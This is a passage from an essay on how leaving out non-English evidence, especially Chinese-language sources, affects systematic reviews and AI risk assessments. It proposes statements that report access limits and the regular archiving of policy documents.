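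The four exceptions affected 13 conclusions. For 12 of them, removing the non-English papers left the agency with no usable data on which to base a conclusion. For the other, removing a German study with a different result made a treatment for shoulder injuries look beneficial. Seven of the ten papers responsible were in Chinese and three were in German, and the agency had rated all ten as highly prone to bias.

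Removing non-English papers may change medical reviews so little partly because the reviews contain few of them to begin with. *Grey literature in systematic reviews* covers 129 medical meta-analyses. In nearly all of them, the reviewers had looked for non-English studies, yet only 34 of the 780 studies they included (4.4%) were not in English. This kind of test also cannot show the effect of papers that the reviewers never found. If medical databases omit most Chinese journals, it will underestimate what those journals could add.

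### How far this applies to AI

Some AI questions, such as whether a training method works, resemble medical ones in that many teams test them and publish in English, so one more study in Chinese would seldom change the answer. Only about 4% of the AI papers in CSET's 2023 corpus had no English text. By contrast, *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science* (Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland, 2016) found that 35.6% of conservation documents from 2014 were not in English.

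Questions about who uses AI, and where, are more like questions in conservation. A conservationist can learn little about owls in Spain from a study of owls in Hokkaido, and a reader can learn little about how a Chinese bank monitors its chatbot from a report on an American bank's. The only evidence may be in the local language, as it was for most of the conclusions that changed in the German reports.

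A single tender or draft standard can show that a government wants a particular system or rule, so tracking government plans differs from reviewing drug trials, where researchers can average the results of ten trials. Research quality also matters less when tracking plans. A company's white paper is good evidence of what the company has promised, even if it is poor evidence that its models are safe.

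No one appears to have tested how evidence in languages other than English affects the conclusions of an AI risk assessment. A team could extend the German study's method by taking 50 conclusions from a published assessment, having readers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean search for evidence on each, and asking assessors to judge the conclusions again with the new documents. Adding documents would reveal relevant evidence the original assessment lacked, which removing documents cannot do.

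### Stating the limits on access

Readers often cannot tell whether a review included a search for work in languages other than English. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 2,271 reviews from three organisations that set standards for reviews and found that about 64% did not specify or discuss any language restriction.

Messingschlager proposes that European researchers on China add short "access-and-constraint statements" to their publications, explaining which sources they could and could not use and how this affected their evidence. Researchers might mention closed archives, databases that were sometimes unavailable, interviews by video, or details they withheld to protect people. Readers could then tell whether Chinese institutions have published nothing on a topic or the researchers could find nothing. Messingschlager does not ask for full disclosure,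 which could endanger people in China.

In such a statement, an AI assessment team might report that it searched CNKI's Chinese-language journals in October 2026 but had no access to its engineering theses, that 40 of 300 official pages would not load from London, and that one author read Chinese while the others relied on a model's translations. The team could write this in minutes if it had kept notes.

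*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on how software analyses students' comments about teaching, shows that a review can report its gaps precisely. It states that the search was conducted only in English and that 527 of the 1,484 texts sought could not be obtained. It also says that these gaps cannot be shown to be random, and it declines to guess from the titles what the missing texts contain.

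A statement does not correct a bias, and authors could use one as an excuse for not looking. It is most useful when it gives numbers, because other researchers can then check whether the missing documents would have mattered.

### Saving documents when they are found

About a fifth of the links to Chinese policy documents that Brussee checked no longer worked after two years. An analyst who waits until publication to save sources may therefore find some gone. Messingschlager recommends keeping a copy of each document and recording when and how the researcher obtained it. For a Chinese government page, the record should include the country from which it loaded, since the same address may fail elsewhere. It should also include the original text, because readers cannot check a translation without it.

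Messingschlager also suggests shared collections, which would keep institutes from all saving the same documents and let every member see when one disappears. Copyright and database licences limit what such a collection can publish. A library could not normally post CNKI theses online, for example, but it could list their titles, authors and dates so that others know they exist. Collections also need rules for documents that could put people at risk.

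Saving copies of a page regularly is more useful than saving it once, because the copies show when a ministry changed a rule or removed a document. Such changes may be evidence of new priorities, but Messingschlager warns against inferring a motive too quickly, and most of the dead links in Brussee's study had an ordinary cause.
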